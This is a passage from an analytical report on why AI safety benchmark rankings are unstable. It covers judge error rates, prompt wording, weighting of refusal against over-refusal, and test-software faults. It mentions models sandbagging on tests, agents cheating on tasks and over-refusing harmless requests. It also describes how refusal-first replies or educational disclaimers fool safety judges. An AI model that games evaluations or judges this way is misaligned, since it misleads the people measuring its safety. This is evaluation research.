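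Capability can distort a safety score in either direction. It helps a model spot danger in R-Judge's records, but a weak model can look harmless on AgentHarm because it lacks capability. Reporting a capability score beside the safety score makes both effects easier to see. Subtracting capability from the safety score would be a mistake for some uses, since a deployer who needs a good reviewer benefits from a model's ability to spot danger even if it comes from general capability.

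### The generalizability coefficient

An overall score averages several benchmarks in the hope that their peculiarities cancel out. Educational testing has a way to check whether they do. A pupil's mark depends partly on ability and partly on which questions came up, and generalizability theory estimates how much each contributes. For models that all take the same benchmarks, the basic formula is:

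G = V_model / (V_model + V_mix / k)

V_model is the variance from lasting differences between models, which would remain if the models were tested on every benchmark of that type. V_mix is the variance from noise and from models doing unusually well or badly on particular benchmarks, and k is the number of benchmarks in the average. G ranges from 0, where the ranking by average score reflects no lasting differences between models, to 1, where other benchmarks of the same type would reproduce the ranking. A benchmark that is equally hard for every model does not lower G, because it does not change the ranking. If V_mix is four times V_model and the score averages four benchmarks, G is 0.5.

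*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six leading models on four benchmarks, which cover social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and the refusal of harmless requests. G was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879. By a rough calculation from the formula, a G of 0.251 would make V_mix about 12 times V_model, and an average would need about 48 benchmarks of this kind to reach a G of 0.8. At the upper end of the interval, V_mix would be about half of V_model, and three benchmarks would be enough.

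A post about the study in February 2026 gave G as 0.000 and said that rankings reverse completely. Neither the abstract nor the key findings of the October version repeat the claim about rankings, and the key findings state that the study does not prove that the true value is zero. Gringras now makes a weaker but better supported claim, that a score should not be used to decide whether to deploy a model if its reliability could be anything from useless to very good.

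All six models were leading ones, which probably affected G. G depends on how far apart the models are, so adding an obviously unsafe model could raise it without any change to the benchmarks. A composite can be good enough to screen out the worst models on the market and still be useless for choosing among those that remain.

### Item response theory

A benchmark average gives every prompt equal weight, although some prompts reveal much more about a model than others. Item response theory, another tool from educational testing, estimates the difficulty of each item and the level of each test-taker together. Its simplest version is the Rasch model:

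p = σ(θ − z)

Here p is the probability that a model responds correctly, θ is the model's level on the trait, z is the item's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. p is 50% when θ equals z, 73% when θ is one unit higher than z, and 88% when θ is two units higher.

On its *XSTest* page, Stanford AIMS Lab applies this formula to 81 models' responses to 450 prompts. XSTest pairs harmless prompts that sound dangerous with prompts that are unsafe, so models should answer some and refuse others. The lab fitted the formula to 80% of the responses and used it to predict whether the rest were correct. When one correct and one incorrect response were picked at random, the formula gave the correct one a higher probability of being correct about 90% of the time. Predicting responses well doesn't make θ a good summary of safety, because a model that refuses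 too many harmless prompts and a model that complies with too many unsafe ones can have the same θ.

With several traits, each item can draw on them to a different degree:

p = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ − z)

The a's measure how strongly the item depends on each trait. A request for bomb-making instructions might depend almost entirely on how strictly a model refuses, and a question about a popular myth on how truthful it is. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used statistical models of this family to find their three factors: refusal strictness, truthfulness and harm that depends on context. Since three factors cover most of the variation among 192 AI models on eight benchmarks, many of the benchmarks overlap. A buyer who already uses a refusal benchmark may learn little from a second one, but would learn something new from a test of truthfulness.

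This seems to contradict Wang and colleagues, whose statistical test found no common factors. But they had only 18 models and five measures, too few to detect much structure, and their benchmarks put models in different roles. Three factors also don't determine a single ranking, because a model's place depends on how much weight each factor is given.

Item response theory also makes tests shorter. An item is most informative about a model when the outcome is hardest to predict. In the Rasch model, an item's information is p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the tested model passes it. This is 0.25 at p = 50% and about 0.05 at p = 95%. An adaptive test starts with a rough estimate of the model's level, then repeatedly picks the most informative item and updates the estimate. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report that about ten items chosen this way are enough for several of the benchmarks,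 which cuts the cost by 97% to 99%. They also used answers that didn't fit a model's estimated level to detect simple forms of sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test, and to notice when a provider had replaced the model behind its service.

With shorter tests, evaluators can measure several traits for every candidate model, so they have less practical reason to rely on one score. But shorter tests have the same faults as the full benchmark. Ten items that reproduce a model's AgentHarm score would also reproduce the credit it got for failed attempts.

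### How public indices combine scores

Standard sets of safety tests came about because developers had published few comparable results. For *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues at Stanford listed which models already had public results on five safety benchmarks. They found full results for about one in seven model-benchmark pairs. They then ran all five benchmarks on 24 models.

Current indices differ in what they rank and in how far they combine the results. The December 2026 index from Artificial Analysis combines them most fully, giving each model one score from five evaluations. Four are versions of the public tests FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench. The company built the fifth, which checks whether refusals hold up under common jailbreak techniques. The index does not yet cover malicious tool calls or sycophancy, which its risk taxonomy lists as future scope, so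 a high score gives little information about the kind of behaviour that AgentHarm tests.

Gray Swan tests models on 17 benchmarks and leads with a separate result for each, without an overall score. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organization FAR.AI ranks safeguards by what it would cost an attacker to break them. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, grades companies instead of models. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) reports that seven experts graded nine companies for the institute's Summer 2026 index, and that Anthropic came first overall and in five of six domains. The same panel criticized Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", which its overall rank does not show.

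The table shows the three models that have results on all three tests Gray Swan features on its front page. The first two columns give the chance that a jailbreak succeeds in one attempt, and the last gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task. Lower is better, and the number in brackets is the model's rank among the three.

| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse | Cheating on tasks |
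|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% (1) | 2.9% (1) | 0.8% (1) |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% (2) | 3.3% (2) | 1.1% (2) |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% (3) | 6.2% (3) | 8.0% (3) |

The three models rank in the same order on all three tests, even though cheating on a task has little to do with weapons. Three unrelated orders of three models would match only once in 36 times. But the two weapons tests are similar, and Astra and Sol both come from OpenAI, so the match is weaker evidence than that figure suggests. The gap between the OpenAI models and Gemini is also much larger than the gap between Astra and Sol. Wang and colleagues likewise found large differences between developers in resistance to jailbreaks after adjusting for models' knowledge.

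The company index does not belong in this table because it grades companies rather than models. Its six domains include transparency and governance, which tests of models don't measure, and a company with good policies can still release a model that is easy to jailbreak. Anthropic's grade applies to the whole company, so it can't help anyone choose between two Anthropic models.

### How weights change the order

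An index that combines refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones has to decide how much each is worth. OR-Bench, one of the tests in the Artificial Analysis index, has prompts of both kinds. As Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* page explains, a model should answer the ones that only touch on sensitive subjects and refuse the toxic ones. If r is a model's safety score on harmful requests, c is the share of harmless requests that it answers, and w is the weight on harm, a simple index is:

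S = w × r + (1 − w) × c

Claude-3-Haiku and o3-mini are a real example. Wang and colleagues also tested them on the harmless half of XSTest, where Haiku refused 60% of the prompts and o3-mini refused 30%, so c is 0.40 for Haiku and 0.70 for o3-mini. With AgentHarm safety as r, Haiku scores 0.81 and o3-mini scores 0.77.

| Weight on harm | Claude-3-Haiku | o3-mini | Ranked safer |
|---|---|---|---|
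| 50% | 0.605 | 0.735 | o3-mini |
| 80% | 0.728 | 0.756 | o3-mini |
| 90% | 0.769 | 0.763 | Claude-3-Haiku |

The two models tie when the weight on harmful requests equals the gap in c divided by the sum of the two gaps, which is 0.30/(0.04 + 0.30), or 88%. Haiku therefore wins only if harmful requests count more than seven times as much as harmless ones. That weighting may be right for a public chatbot that gets questions about weapons, but it would make no sense for a tool that summarizes meeting notes.

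Other pairs would swap places at more ordinary weights. Suppose model A refuses 98% of harmful requests and answers 80% of harmless ones, while model B refuses 92% and answers 95%. They tie when refusals get about 71% of the weight. B leads 93.0 to 92.0 if refusals get two thirds of the weight, but A leads 93.5 to 92.8 if they get three quarters. Both weightings emphasize refusals, and nothing in the test results justifies choosing one over the other.

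If one model beats another on both refusals and harmless answers, it ranks higher overall no matter how much a reader values each part. If it leads on only one, the ranking depends on the weights. When the publisher of an index shows the separate scores, readers can calculate the weight at which the two models would swap places and decide which side of it their intended use falls on.

The stated weights can also be misleading, because a part on which all models score alike has little effect on the ranking. In the XSTest results from Wang and colleagues, models refused 83% to 100% of the unsafe prompts and 0% to 60% of the harmless ones. If an index gave the unsafe prompts two thirds of the weight, they could separate two models by at most 11 points, while the harmless prompts, with one third, could separate them by up to 20. The index would rank models mostly by how rarely they refuse harmless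 requests, even though most of its weight is on the unsafe prompts.

An overall score has to weight the two kinds of error, but models do not necessarily trade one for the other. Wang and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.01) across 17 models between safety on AgentHarm and refusing harmless prompts. Haiku is cautious on both, but o3-mini is nearly as safe on AgentHarm and refuses half as many harmless prompts. Seventeen models are too few to rule out a moderate trade-off.

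## Does the choice of judge decide which model looks safer?

Most of the scores compared so far depend on a judge that classified each response as harmful or harmless. In Andriushchenko and colleagues' experiment, two judges ranked two Claude models in opposite orders, so the choice of judge can change which model looks safer. The arithmetic of a judge's mistakes is the easiest way to see how this happens.

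### How mistakes turn into a ranking

Suppose a tester tries each harmful goal once. Let a be the true success rate, the share of goals on which the model really does respond harmfully. The judge flags harmful responses at its TPR and harmless ones at its FPR, so on average the measured attack success rate is:

expected ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues apply this formula to two equally vulnerable systems, each with a true rate of 0.5. The judge is right about 80% of the responses from each system, but the expected ASR is 0.46 for the first and 0.60 for the second. The judge's error rates can be calculated from these figures. When half the responses are harmful, 80% accuracy means that the TPR is 0.6 higher than the FPR. An ASR of 0.46 means that the two add up to 0.92, so the TPR is 0.76 and the FPR is 0.16 for the first system. For the second, the TPR is 0.90 and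 the FPR is 0.30. The judge misses more harm from the first system and raises more false alarms about the second, which accuracy alone doesn't show.

A small change to the example produces a reversal:

| System | True rate | TPR | FPR | Expected ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| Second | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| First, if more vulnerable | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.49 |

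At a true rate of 0.55, the first system is less safe than the second but still looks safer by 11 points. Its true rate would have to reach about 0.73 for the two scores to be equal.

If a judge has the same error rates on both systems, it preserves their order on average but shrinks the gap between them. The measured gap is the true gap multiplied by the judge's true positive rate minus its false positive rate. If that difference is 0.6, a true gap of 10 points is measured as 6 on average, and chance can more easily reverse the order.

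Judges make different errors on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a report that Claude 2.1 had a distinctive way of responding safely, which a rule-based judge and a GPT-4 judge both often misclassified as harmful, an error they rarely made on other models. They also cite evidence that judges favor text from the model they are built on.

Error rates differ even more from one judge to another. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, gave four judges the same 596 responses. Three people had labelled each response, and Gao took the majority view as correct. One judge was the HarmBench classifier, a model trained for this job, and the others were small chat models with short grading instructions. Gao's published figures imply the following rates:

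| Judge | TPR | FPR | Share of responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97% | 16% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65% | 13% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 1% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 1% | 3% |

The human annotators considered 45% of the responses harmful, while the attack success rate for the same responses ranged from 3% to 53% depending on which of the four judges scored them. Gao did not tune the chat models' instructions, and larger models would probably do better. But when two papers report different attack success rates, the difference may come from their judges.

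### Twelve wordings of the same instructions

A single judge model can also give different results when its instructions change. In Zhang's experiment with six models, the judge, Claude Sonnet 4-6, received twelve different sets of instructions. In six of them it had to break each response into separate claims, and in the other six it had to assess the response as a whole. Half of each group described the judge as an experienced safety specialist, and the other half only described the task. Each of these four types had three wordings. All twelve sets defined harm as specific, actionable information that enables the behaviour in the request.

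The table gives the lowest and highest share of harmful responses for each model across the twelve wordings.

| Model | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4-6 | 4.8% | 21.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% |

DeepSeek's rate varied by 24.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 20.4 to 28.7. Most of the variation came from phrasing. Three wordings of the same type of instructions, all asking for the same procedure, could move DeepSeek's rate by 20.1 points. Copyright requests were the most sensitive to wording and make up a quarter of the benchmark, so changes in their rate alone could move an overall rate by about 10 points.

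The wordings affected the models' rates unevenly. GPT-4.1's rate barely changed. Instructions to assess the whole response raised the average rate for five models but lowered MiniMax's from about 3% to under 1%. Under the formula, a reversal requires such uneven effects.

Even so, the order mostly held, with a mean tau of 0.89. MiniMax stayed first and DeepSeek stayed last under all twelve wordings, although MiniMax tied with GPT-4.1 under one. Only two pairs changed places. GLM-5 had a higher harmful rate than Sonnet under nine wordings, a lower rate under two, and the same rate under one. Kimi had a lower rate than Sonnet under eleven wordings and a higher rate, by 0.6 points, under the other. Both pairs include Sonnet, which was judging its own responses, so a bias toward its own text could have contributed to these changes.

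Zhang also reports a reversal percentage for each pair, calculated with a bootstrap, which is a way of estimating the effect of chance. Zhang drew a new set of requests at random from the original ones, with repeats allowed, recalculated the rankings, and did this 1,000 times. The percentage is the share of these resamples in which at least two of the twelve wordings produced different rankings of the pair.

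The figure for GLM-5 and Sonnet was 83.6%. This does not mean that ten of the twelve wordings reversed their order. The figure was 67.9% for Kimi and Sonnet, 55.8% for GPT-4.1 and Kimi, and 51.5% for GPT-4.1 and MiniMax. The models in the last two pairs never changed places in the original data, but each pair tied under one wording. A tie can go either way in a resample, which probably explains why both figures are close to 50%.

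When Zhang divided the instructions among three judge models, the mean tau fell to 0.74, which means two rankings disagreed on about two of the 15 pairs on average. The design can't show how much of the drop came from changing the judge, because each judge also had its own set of wordings. For example, GLM-5 found the most harm, but it had the third wording of every type, and those wordings had produced the highest average rates when Sonnet was the only judge.

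No human labels exist for these responses, so the experiment can't show which wording is right. MiniMax's stable first place could also be wrong if all twelve wordings led the judge to miss the same kind of harm.

### False alarms under attack

Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, collected 6,642 human labels to check how judges rate responses from models under attack. They used 100 HarmBench requests, four open-weight models and five methods of eliciting harmful content, including simply asking for it. People labelled only the responses that StrongREJECT, an automatic judge, had flagged. Four other judges then rated the labelled responses.

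The researchers balanced part of the data so that half the responses from each combination of model and attack were harmful. A judge that guessed would therefore be right 50% of the time. On responses to plain requests, the HarmBench classifier was right about 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for the larger of two Gemma models. A different alarm threshold would not have helped much. Another judge, JailJudge, scored a harmful response from Llama higher than a harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack, where guessing would give 50%.

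Gao found that the same HarmBench classifier was right about 90% of the time. The difference probably comes largely from the choice of responses. Gao's set included ordinary refusals, which are easy to recognize, while Schwinn and colleagues kept only responses that StrongREJECT had already flagged as harmful. StrongREJECT had therefore misjudged every harmless response in that group, and similar judges were likely to misjudge them too. The judges' near-chance accuracy applies to these contested responses, and they would do better on everything a model produces.

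The contested responses still matter a great deal, because an ASR counts the responses a judge flags. Schwinn and colleagues corrected each attack's ASR by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that people also considered harmful. In one comparison, the attack with the highest ASR before the correction had the lowest afterwards. In this study, that attack tried up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of a request and kept the response a judge rated most harmful.

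This method gives the judge thousands of chances to make a mistake. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses. If its errors are independent and it scores 50 harmless responses to each request, it will flag at least one for about 39.5% of requests. The ASR would then be nearly 40% even though no attack had worked.

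The corrected order could still be wrong, because multiplying by precision removes false alarms but doesn't add back the harmful responses that the judge missed. Human reviewers didn't check the responses that StrongREJECT rated safe, so we can't tell from the study whether it missed more harm from some attacks than from others. Precision also depends on how common harmful responses are, so a figure from one attack or model can't simply be applied to another. For example, a judge that flags 90% of harmful responses and 10% of harmless ones has a precision of 90% when half the responses are harmful, but only 50% when a tenth of them are.

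Changing the judge can reorder attacks without reordering models. Nguyen and colleagues compared three scoring methods and found that two ranked one family of attacks first of eight while the third ranked it last, but all three ranked the same three models in the same order. That makes sense if a judge's errors depend mainly on the type of attack, because every model then gets a similar mix of errors. A judge that makes different errors on different models could still reverse their order.

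### Replies that sound safe

Some models apologize or add warnings more often than others. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, tested whether such habits affect a judge's verdict. They took 300 harmful replies and 300 refusals from a public jailbreak collection and added a fixed sentence or two before or after each. Because the replies themselves were unchanged, a reliable judge should have reached the same verdict with or without the additions.

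Most of the judges rarely changed their verdicts, but GPT-4o-mini changed 19.9% of its correct "unsafe" verdicts to "safe" when the harmful reply began with a short refusal. Its verdicts differed on only 0.5% of replies when it judged the same unaltered text three times. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.4% of its verdicts when replies began with the same refusal. Llama Guard 4, a model made to filter harmful content, changed 12.3% when the added text claimed an educational purpose. A similar model from OpenAI, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, never changed more than 1.2%.

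The effect also depended on which model had written the reply. With the refusal added, GPT-4o-mini changed its verdict on 27 of the 70 harmful Vicuna-13B replies it had flagged, but on only 6 of 74 from GPT-4, so its TPR fell much further for Vicuna. If both models tended to refuse first and then comply, this judge would make Vicuna look safer than GPT-4 even if they complied equally often.

*Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) had earlier measured the effect on comparisons between models. Eleven judges chose the safer of two models' responses, before and after the researchers added an apology to every response from one model. The apology changed that model's win rate by more than two points with most judges. It raised the win rate by 10 to 15 points with five judges, enough to overturn a small lead, but lowered it by 8 points with a judge called Command R. When the two responses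 were identical except for the apology, one judge preferred the apologetic version almost every time.

Swapping the order in which the judge read the responses had an even larger effect, changing the win rate by up to 29 points. Testers can easily reduce this bias by presenting every pair in both orders and averaging the results. The effect of tone is harder to reduce because tone is part of what the model wrote.

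Zhou and colleagues also ranked the four models that wrote the replies, using the original text without additions. The table leaves out a simple keyword judge. Ranks run from 1 (safest) to 4, and the last column gives the share of bootstrap resamples in which the same model came first.

| Judge | Vicuna | Llama-2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | First place stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, general instructions | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 70% |
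| GPT-4o-mini, content-only instructions | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 53% |
| DeepSeek | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 39% |
| Qwen | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 70% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 68% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 85% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 98% |

Each of the four models ranks safest with at least one judge, and Vicuna moves from first to last when GPT-4o-mini gets different instructions. But the researchers had balanced the collection, with about 75 harmful replies from each model, so it contained no real difference in safety between them. The model that came first was in effect the one whose harmful replies the judge missed most often. GPT-4o-mini, for example, ranked Vicuna safest because it flagged 70 of Vicuna's harmful replies, compared with 72 from Llama-2, 74 from GPT-4 and 75 from GPT-3.5.

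Some of those misses may have been correct judgments, because human annotators disagreed with about 8% of the collection's labels. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the data can't support a stable leaderboard, and they don't claim that their added sentences reversed any ranking. The 98% for gpt-oss-safeguard means that Llama-2 would probably come first again if the judge saw other replies of the same kind. It doesn't show that the ranking is correct, because the same thing would happen if the judge consistently missed more of Llama-2's harmful replies than other models'.

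### Judges that keep their own definition

A company with its own safety policy can put that policy in the judge's instructions, but this only helps if the judge follows it. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested whether 13 judges do, mostly by asking them to classify users' requests as safe or unsafe. The tests included 779 human-labeled examples in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese.

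The researchers first gave the judges an ordinary safety policy, then changed it. Under one new version, any mention of self-harm was safe and any mention of sexual content was unsafe. Under the other, stricter version, even neutral information about a sensitive subject was unsafe. On the multilingual examples, the new definitions should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts, but the judges changed only about 5% on average. Under the original policy, the judges were about as accurate without a definition as with one. They had apparently learned a similar definition in training and mostly kept using it.

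Two further tests suggest that the judges understood the instructions. When the policy said that only ball sports were unsafe, most judges applied it correctly, although some still labelled conventionally harmful material unsafe. The researchers also asked the judges to sort the original examples into "class 1" and "class 2" under the same rules. With no mention of safety to point to the old definitions, the judges responded more than twice as much to the changed ones.

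If a tester gets the same order of models with a strict and a lenient definition of harm, the order may hold under both definitions, or the judge may have used its own definition each time. To check, the tester could include some responses that the two definitions classify differently and see whether the verdicts change.

Alloula and colleagues' new definitions changed few verdicts, although they differed in meaning from the old ones. Zhang's wordings all meant much the same thing, yet they moved DeepSeek's rate by 24 points. The two experiments used different materials and measures, so the sizes aren't comparable, but together they suggest that judges can be sensitive to phrasing even when they are insensitive to meaning.

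Judges also apply different definitions of "unsafe". *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that several judges mostly agreed about violence. But in a category that included advice in regulated fields, Claude Haiku rated most responses unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice. A model that readily answers medical or legal questions would therefore look less safe with Haiku as the judge than with the others. Neither judgment is necessarily wrong, because people also disagree about whether models should answer such questions.

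### Whether a better judge would help

Using a more capable model as the judge helps only if the instructions are sound. *JailMeter* (2026) tested several evaluation methods with judge models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.1. Most methods improved with stronger models, but one counted any response related to the harmful question as a success. Stronger models applied this loose standard more thoroughly, which inflated the results further. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) also found that evaluation methods with the same judge model differed substantially in how well they agreed with people. The best methods broke the decision into parts.

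*GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did this with a separate checklist for each harmful question. Each checklist names the things and steps that a useful answer would have to include, and the judge only checks whether they are there. This reduced the variance between three judge models by at least 76% compared with existing methods. On 700 randomly chosen cases, the judges agreed with two human experts 89% to 97% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 93% of the time. These figures look much better than those of Schwinn and colleagues, but they come from a random sample, not only from cases that had already fooled a judge.

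A checklist also fixes a particular definition of harm. Under this one, a response that complies but gets the details wrong scores few or no points, whereas Schwinn and colleagues' annotators could call it harmful because the model had tried to help. A model that often complies but makes mistakes could therefore rank as safer under the checklist than under the annotators' standard. The checklist is closer to measuring the danger a response poses today, while the annotators' standard is closer to measuring the model's willingness to comply.

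Panels of several judges help only partly, because a vote can cancel out independent errors but not shared ones. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that a carefully chosen panel agreed better with people and was less sensitive to tone, but it didn't remove the problem. In Schwinn and colleagues' data, judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. When all but one of the judges got a response wrong, that last judge also did much worse than usual.

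Testers can also keep an imperfect judge and correct its scores. Solving the formula at the start of this section for the true rate gives:

a = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Statisticians call this the Rogan-Gladen correction. It restores the right order in the earlier example, changing 0.49 to 0.55 for the first system and 0.60 to 0.50 for the second. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of scientific peer review, used it to correct the results of a GPT-5.4 judge that decided whether two reviewers had made the same criticism. Measured against human labels, the judge caught 87.1% of matches and wrongly reported a match in 3.2% of other cases. The correction didn't change the study's main conclusions.

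Applying the same TPR and FPR to every model rescales the scores without changing their order. Correcting a reversal requires separate error rates for each model, so people have to label responses from each one, including some that the judge passed as safe. With only 100 labeled harmful responses from one model, a measured TPR of 0.76 has a margin of error of about 8 points. The correction also divides by TPR − FPR, which magnifies any error in the measured ASR. If the difference is 0.6, an error of 3 points becomes 5, and if it is 0.1, the same error becomes 30.

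## Can prompt format and test software reverse the order of two models?

Before a judge can rate an answer, a tester has to word the question, set how the model picks its words and write software that extracts the answer from the text. The full set of these choices, called a configuration, includes the prompt template, the answer format, any worked examples in the prompt, the scoring rule and the software package. Many papers specify only part of their configuration, so other testers fill in the rest with their own defaults.

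### One model, several scores

In late 2024, the AI safety institutes of the US, the UK and Singapore gave the same math problems to Llama-3.1 405B. All three put eight worked examples in the prompt and asked for step-by-step reasoning. Their scores still differed by more than five percentage points, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. The institutes shared their code and transcripts and traced the gap to how the software extracted the final answer and the limit it set on the length of the model's response. After the fix, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the US institute's 96.4% and the UK institute's 94.8%.

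On a reading test that included unanswerable questions, the UK institute measured a score of 73.3, Singapore's 77.5 and the US's 82.7. This time the gap came from deliberate choices, as the US team had asked for reasoning and tuned its prompt to the test, while the others gave basic instructions. All three tested the same model, so no reversal was possible, but if each had tested a different model, the prompt alone could have put a weaker one ahead.

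Even ready-made test packages can give the same model different scores. In *SafetyRepro*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) ran Qwen2.5-7B through three popular packages with the same nominal settings. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular myths, it scored 46.0% with lm-evaluation-harness, 61.7% with HELM and 67.7% with Inspect. On BBQ, a test of social bias, it scored 91.0% with HELM and 68.3% with Inspect.

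These gaps of about 22 points arise at least partly because the packages score different things. On TruthfulQA, lm-evaluation-harness compares the probabilities the model assigns to the full text of each answer. Inspect labels the answers A to D and compares the probabilities of the letters, and HELM ranks the answers in its own joint format. A model can give the right letter the highest probability while giving the wording of the right answer a low one. The packages may also have drawn different sets of 300 questions, so Li and colleagues can't say how much each difference contributed.

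### Three models under 48 configurations

To see whether such choices change a ranking, Li and colleagues tested three open-weight models compressed to run on consumer hardware: Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-1.5-9B. They used TruthfulQA, BBQ, XSTest, CrowS-Pairs and ToxiGen, which tests whether a model recognizes implicit hate speech.

Each configuration combined one of four prompt templates with zero, three or five worked examples. The software either read the model's written answer or compared the likelihoods of the possible answers. For written answers, the model either always chose the most probable next word or sampled at a temperature of 0.3 or 0.7, where a higher temperature means more randomness. Likelihood scoring involves no sampling, so there are 36 configurations with written answers and 12 with likelihoods. CrowS-Pairs allows only likelihood scoring. Across all models and benchmarks,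 this makes 612 cells, each with one model's score on one benchmark under one configuration.

For each pair of models, the reversal rate is the share of configurations whose verdict goes against the majority:

reversal rate = min(N_A, N_B) / N

N_A is the number of configurations that put model A ahead, N_B is the number that put model B ahead, and N is the total, including ties. A rate of 0 means that no two configurations put the models in opposite orders, although some may produce a tie. The highest possible rate is 0.5, which occurs when the configurations split evenly between the two models. The highest rate for any pair on TruthfulQA was 0.479, or 23 of 48 configurations. Two testers who each picked a configuration at random would disagree about that pair roughly half the time.

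For each benchmark, the table gives the highest reversal rate of any pair of models. The number in brackets is how many of the six possible orders of the three models occurred. The "standard" column leaves out the step-by-step prompt and the temperature of 0.7, which have been used less often on these benchmarks.

| Benchmark | All | Standard | Written answers only | Likelihoods only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
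| TruthfulQA | 0.479 (5) | 0.407 (4) | 0.361 (4) | 0.000 (1) |
| BBQ | 0.438 (4) | 0.407 (3) | 0.250 (3) | 0.083 (2) |
| ToxiGen | 0.354 (5) | 0.444 (4) | 0.361 (5) | 0.417 (3) |
| XSTest | 0.292 (6) | 0.333 (5) | 0.361 (6) | 0.167 (3) |
| CrowS-Pairs | 0.250 (3) | 0.000 (2) | – | 0.250 (3) |

On XSTest, a tester could produce any of the six possible orders of the three models by choosing the configuration. One of these orders appears only at a temperature of 0.7, and five remain without the less standard settings. XSTest still has the lowest maximum rate of the four benchmarks with 48 configurations. Reaching all six orders doesn't mean that the ranking is close to random, because a single configuration can add an order to the count.

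The reversal rate counts a lead of one question out of 295 the same as a lead of 50, so two equally good models could easily have a rate close to 0.5. But some reversals on TruthfulQA are too large to explain this way. When the models wrote out their answers to the shortest prompt, with no examples, Yi came first, at least 15 points ahead of Mistral, and Qwen came last. When the software compared likelihoods instead, Mistral came first and Yi last. Both orders held in three random subsamples of the questions.

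All 12 configurations that scored answers by likelihood gave the same order on TruthfulQA. The order reversed only when the tester also considered written answers. Among configurations that used written answers alone, up to 36% gave the opposite order from the majority.

Larger models may be less sensitive to configuration on some of these tests. Li and colleagues ran bigger versions of Qwen and Yi under four narrow configurations. On XSTest, the gap between a model's best and worst scores shrank from 35 points to 7 for Qwen and from 14 to 2 for Yi. On TruthfulQA, the gap grew for both, to 63 points for Qwen and 28 for Yi. Li and colleagues did not test the leading proprietary models.

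### When the software loses the answer

*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) used ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to check the software behind eight cybersecurity benchmarks. These benchmarks test knowledge and analysis, not whether a model refuses to help attackers, but they go from prompt to score through the same steps as refusal tests.

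Some of the faults changed scores by tens of points. The software for RedSage-Bench stopped a model's output at the first line break. Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so it was cut off before it could answer. Letting it finish and removing the reasoning before scoring raised its score by 85.9 points. On one CTI-Bench task, the software could read only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 answers. Both were correct, and the scoring rule dropped unreadable answers from the total, so Gemma-4 scored 100%. Counting all 1,000 questions would have given it 0.2%. With a method that could read its answers, it scored 70.9%.

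Berriche and colleagues then ranked the models on each benchmark twice, once with the original software and once with common rules for prompts, output length, reading answers and scoring. The questions and correct answers stayed the same. All ten models except GPT-5.4 moved at least three places on at least one benchmark. Gemma-4 rose three to seven places on all eight. Spearman's rho between the two rankings was −0.47 on MMLU-CS, a set of 100 computer security questions, and 0.03 on SecEval. On the other six benchmarks it ranged from 0.42 to 0.73.

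The choice of questions doesn't explain these changes. When the researchers resampled the questions 5,000 times, every move of three or more places kept its direction in at least 97.7% of the resamples. They did not measure how much the results would vary if the models answered the same questions again.

The new order is clearly better where the old software never received a model's answer, but elsewhere it isn't necessarily right, because the choice of method is open to dispute. On RedSage-Bench, Gemma scored 45.7% and Qwen3.6 scored 85.9% when the software graded their written answers. When it compared the likelihoods of the options, Gemma scored 86.6% and Qwen3.6 scored 59.2%. This reversal occurred even with the faulty line-break rule removed. Berriche and colleagues do not consider either method better in general.

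### Multiple choice and open-ended questions

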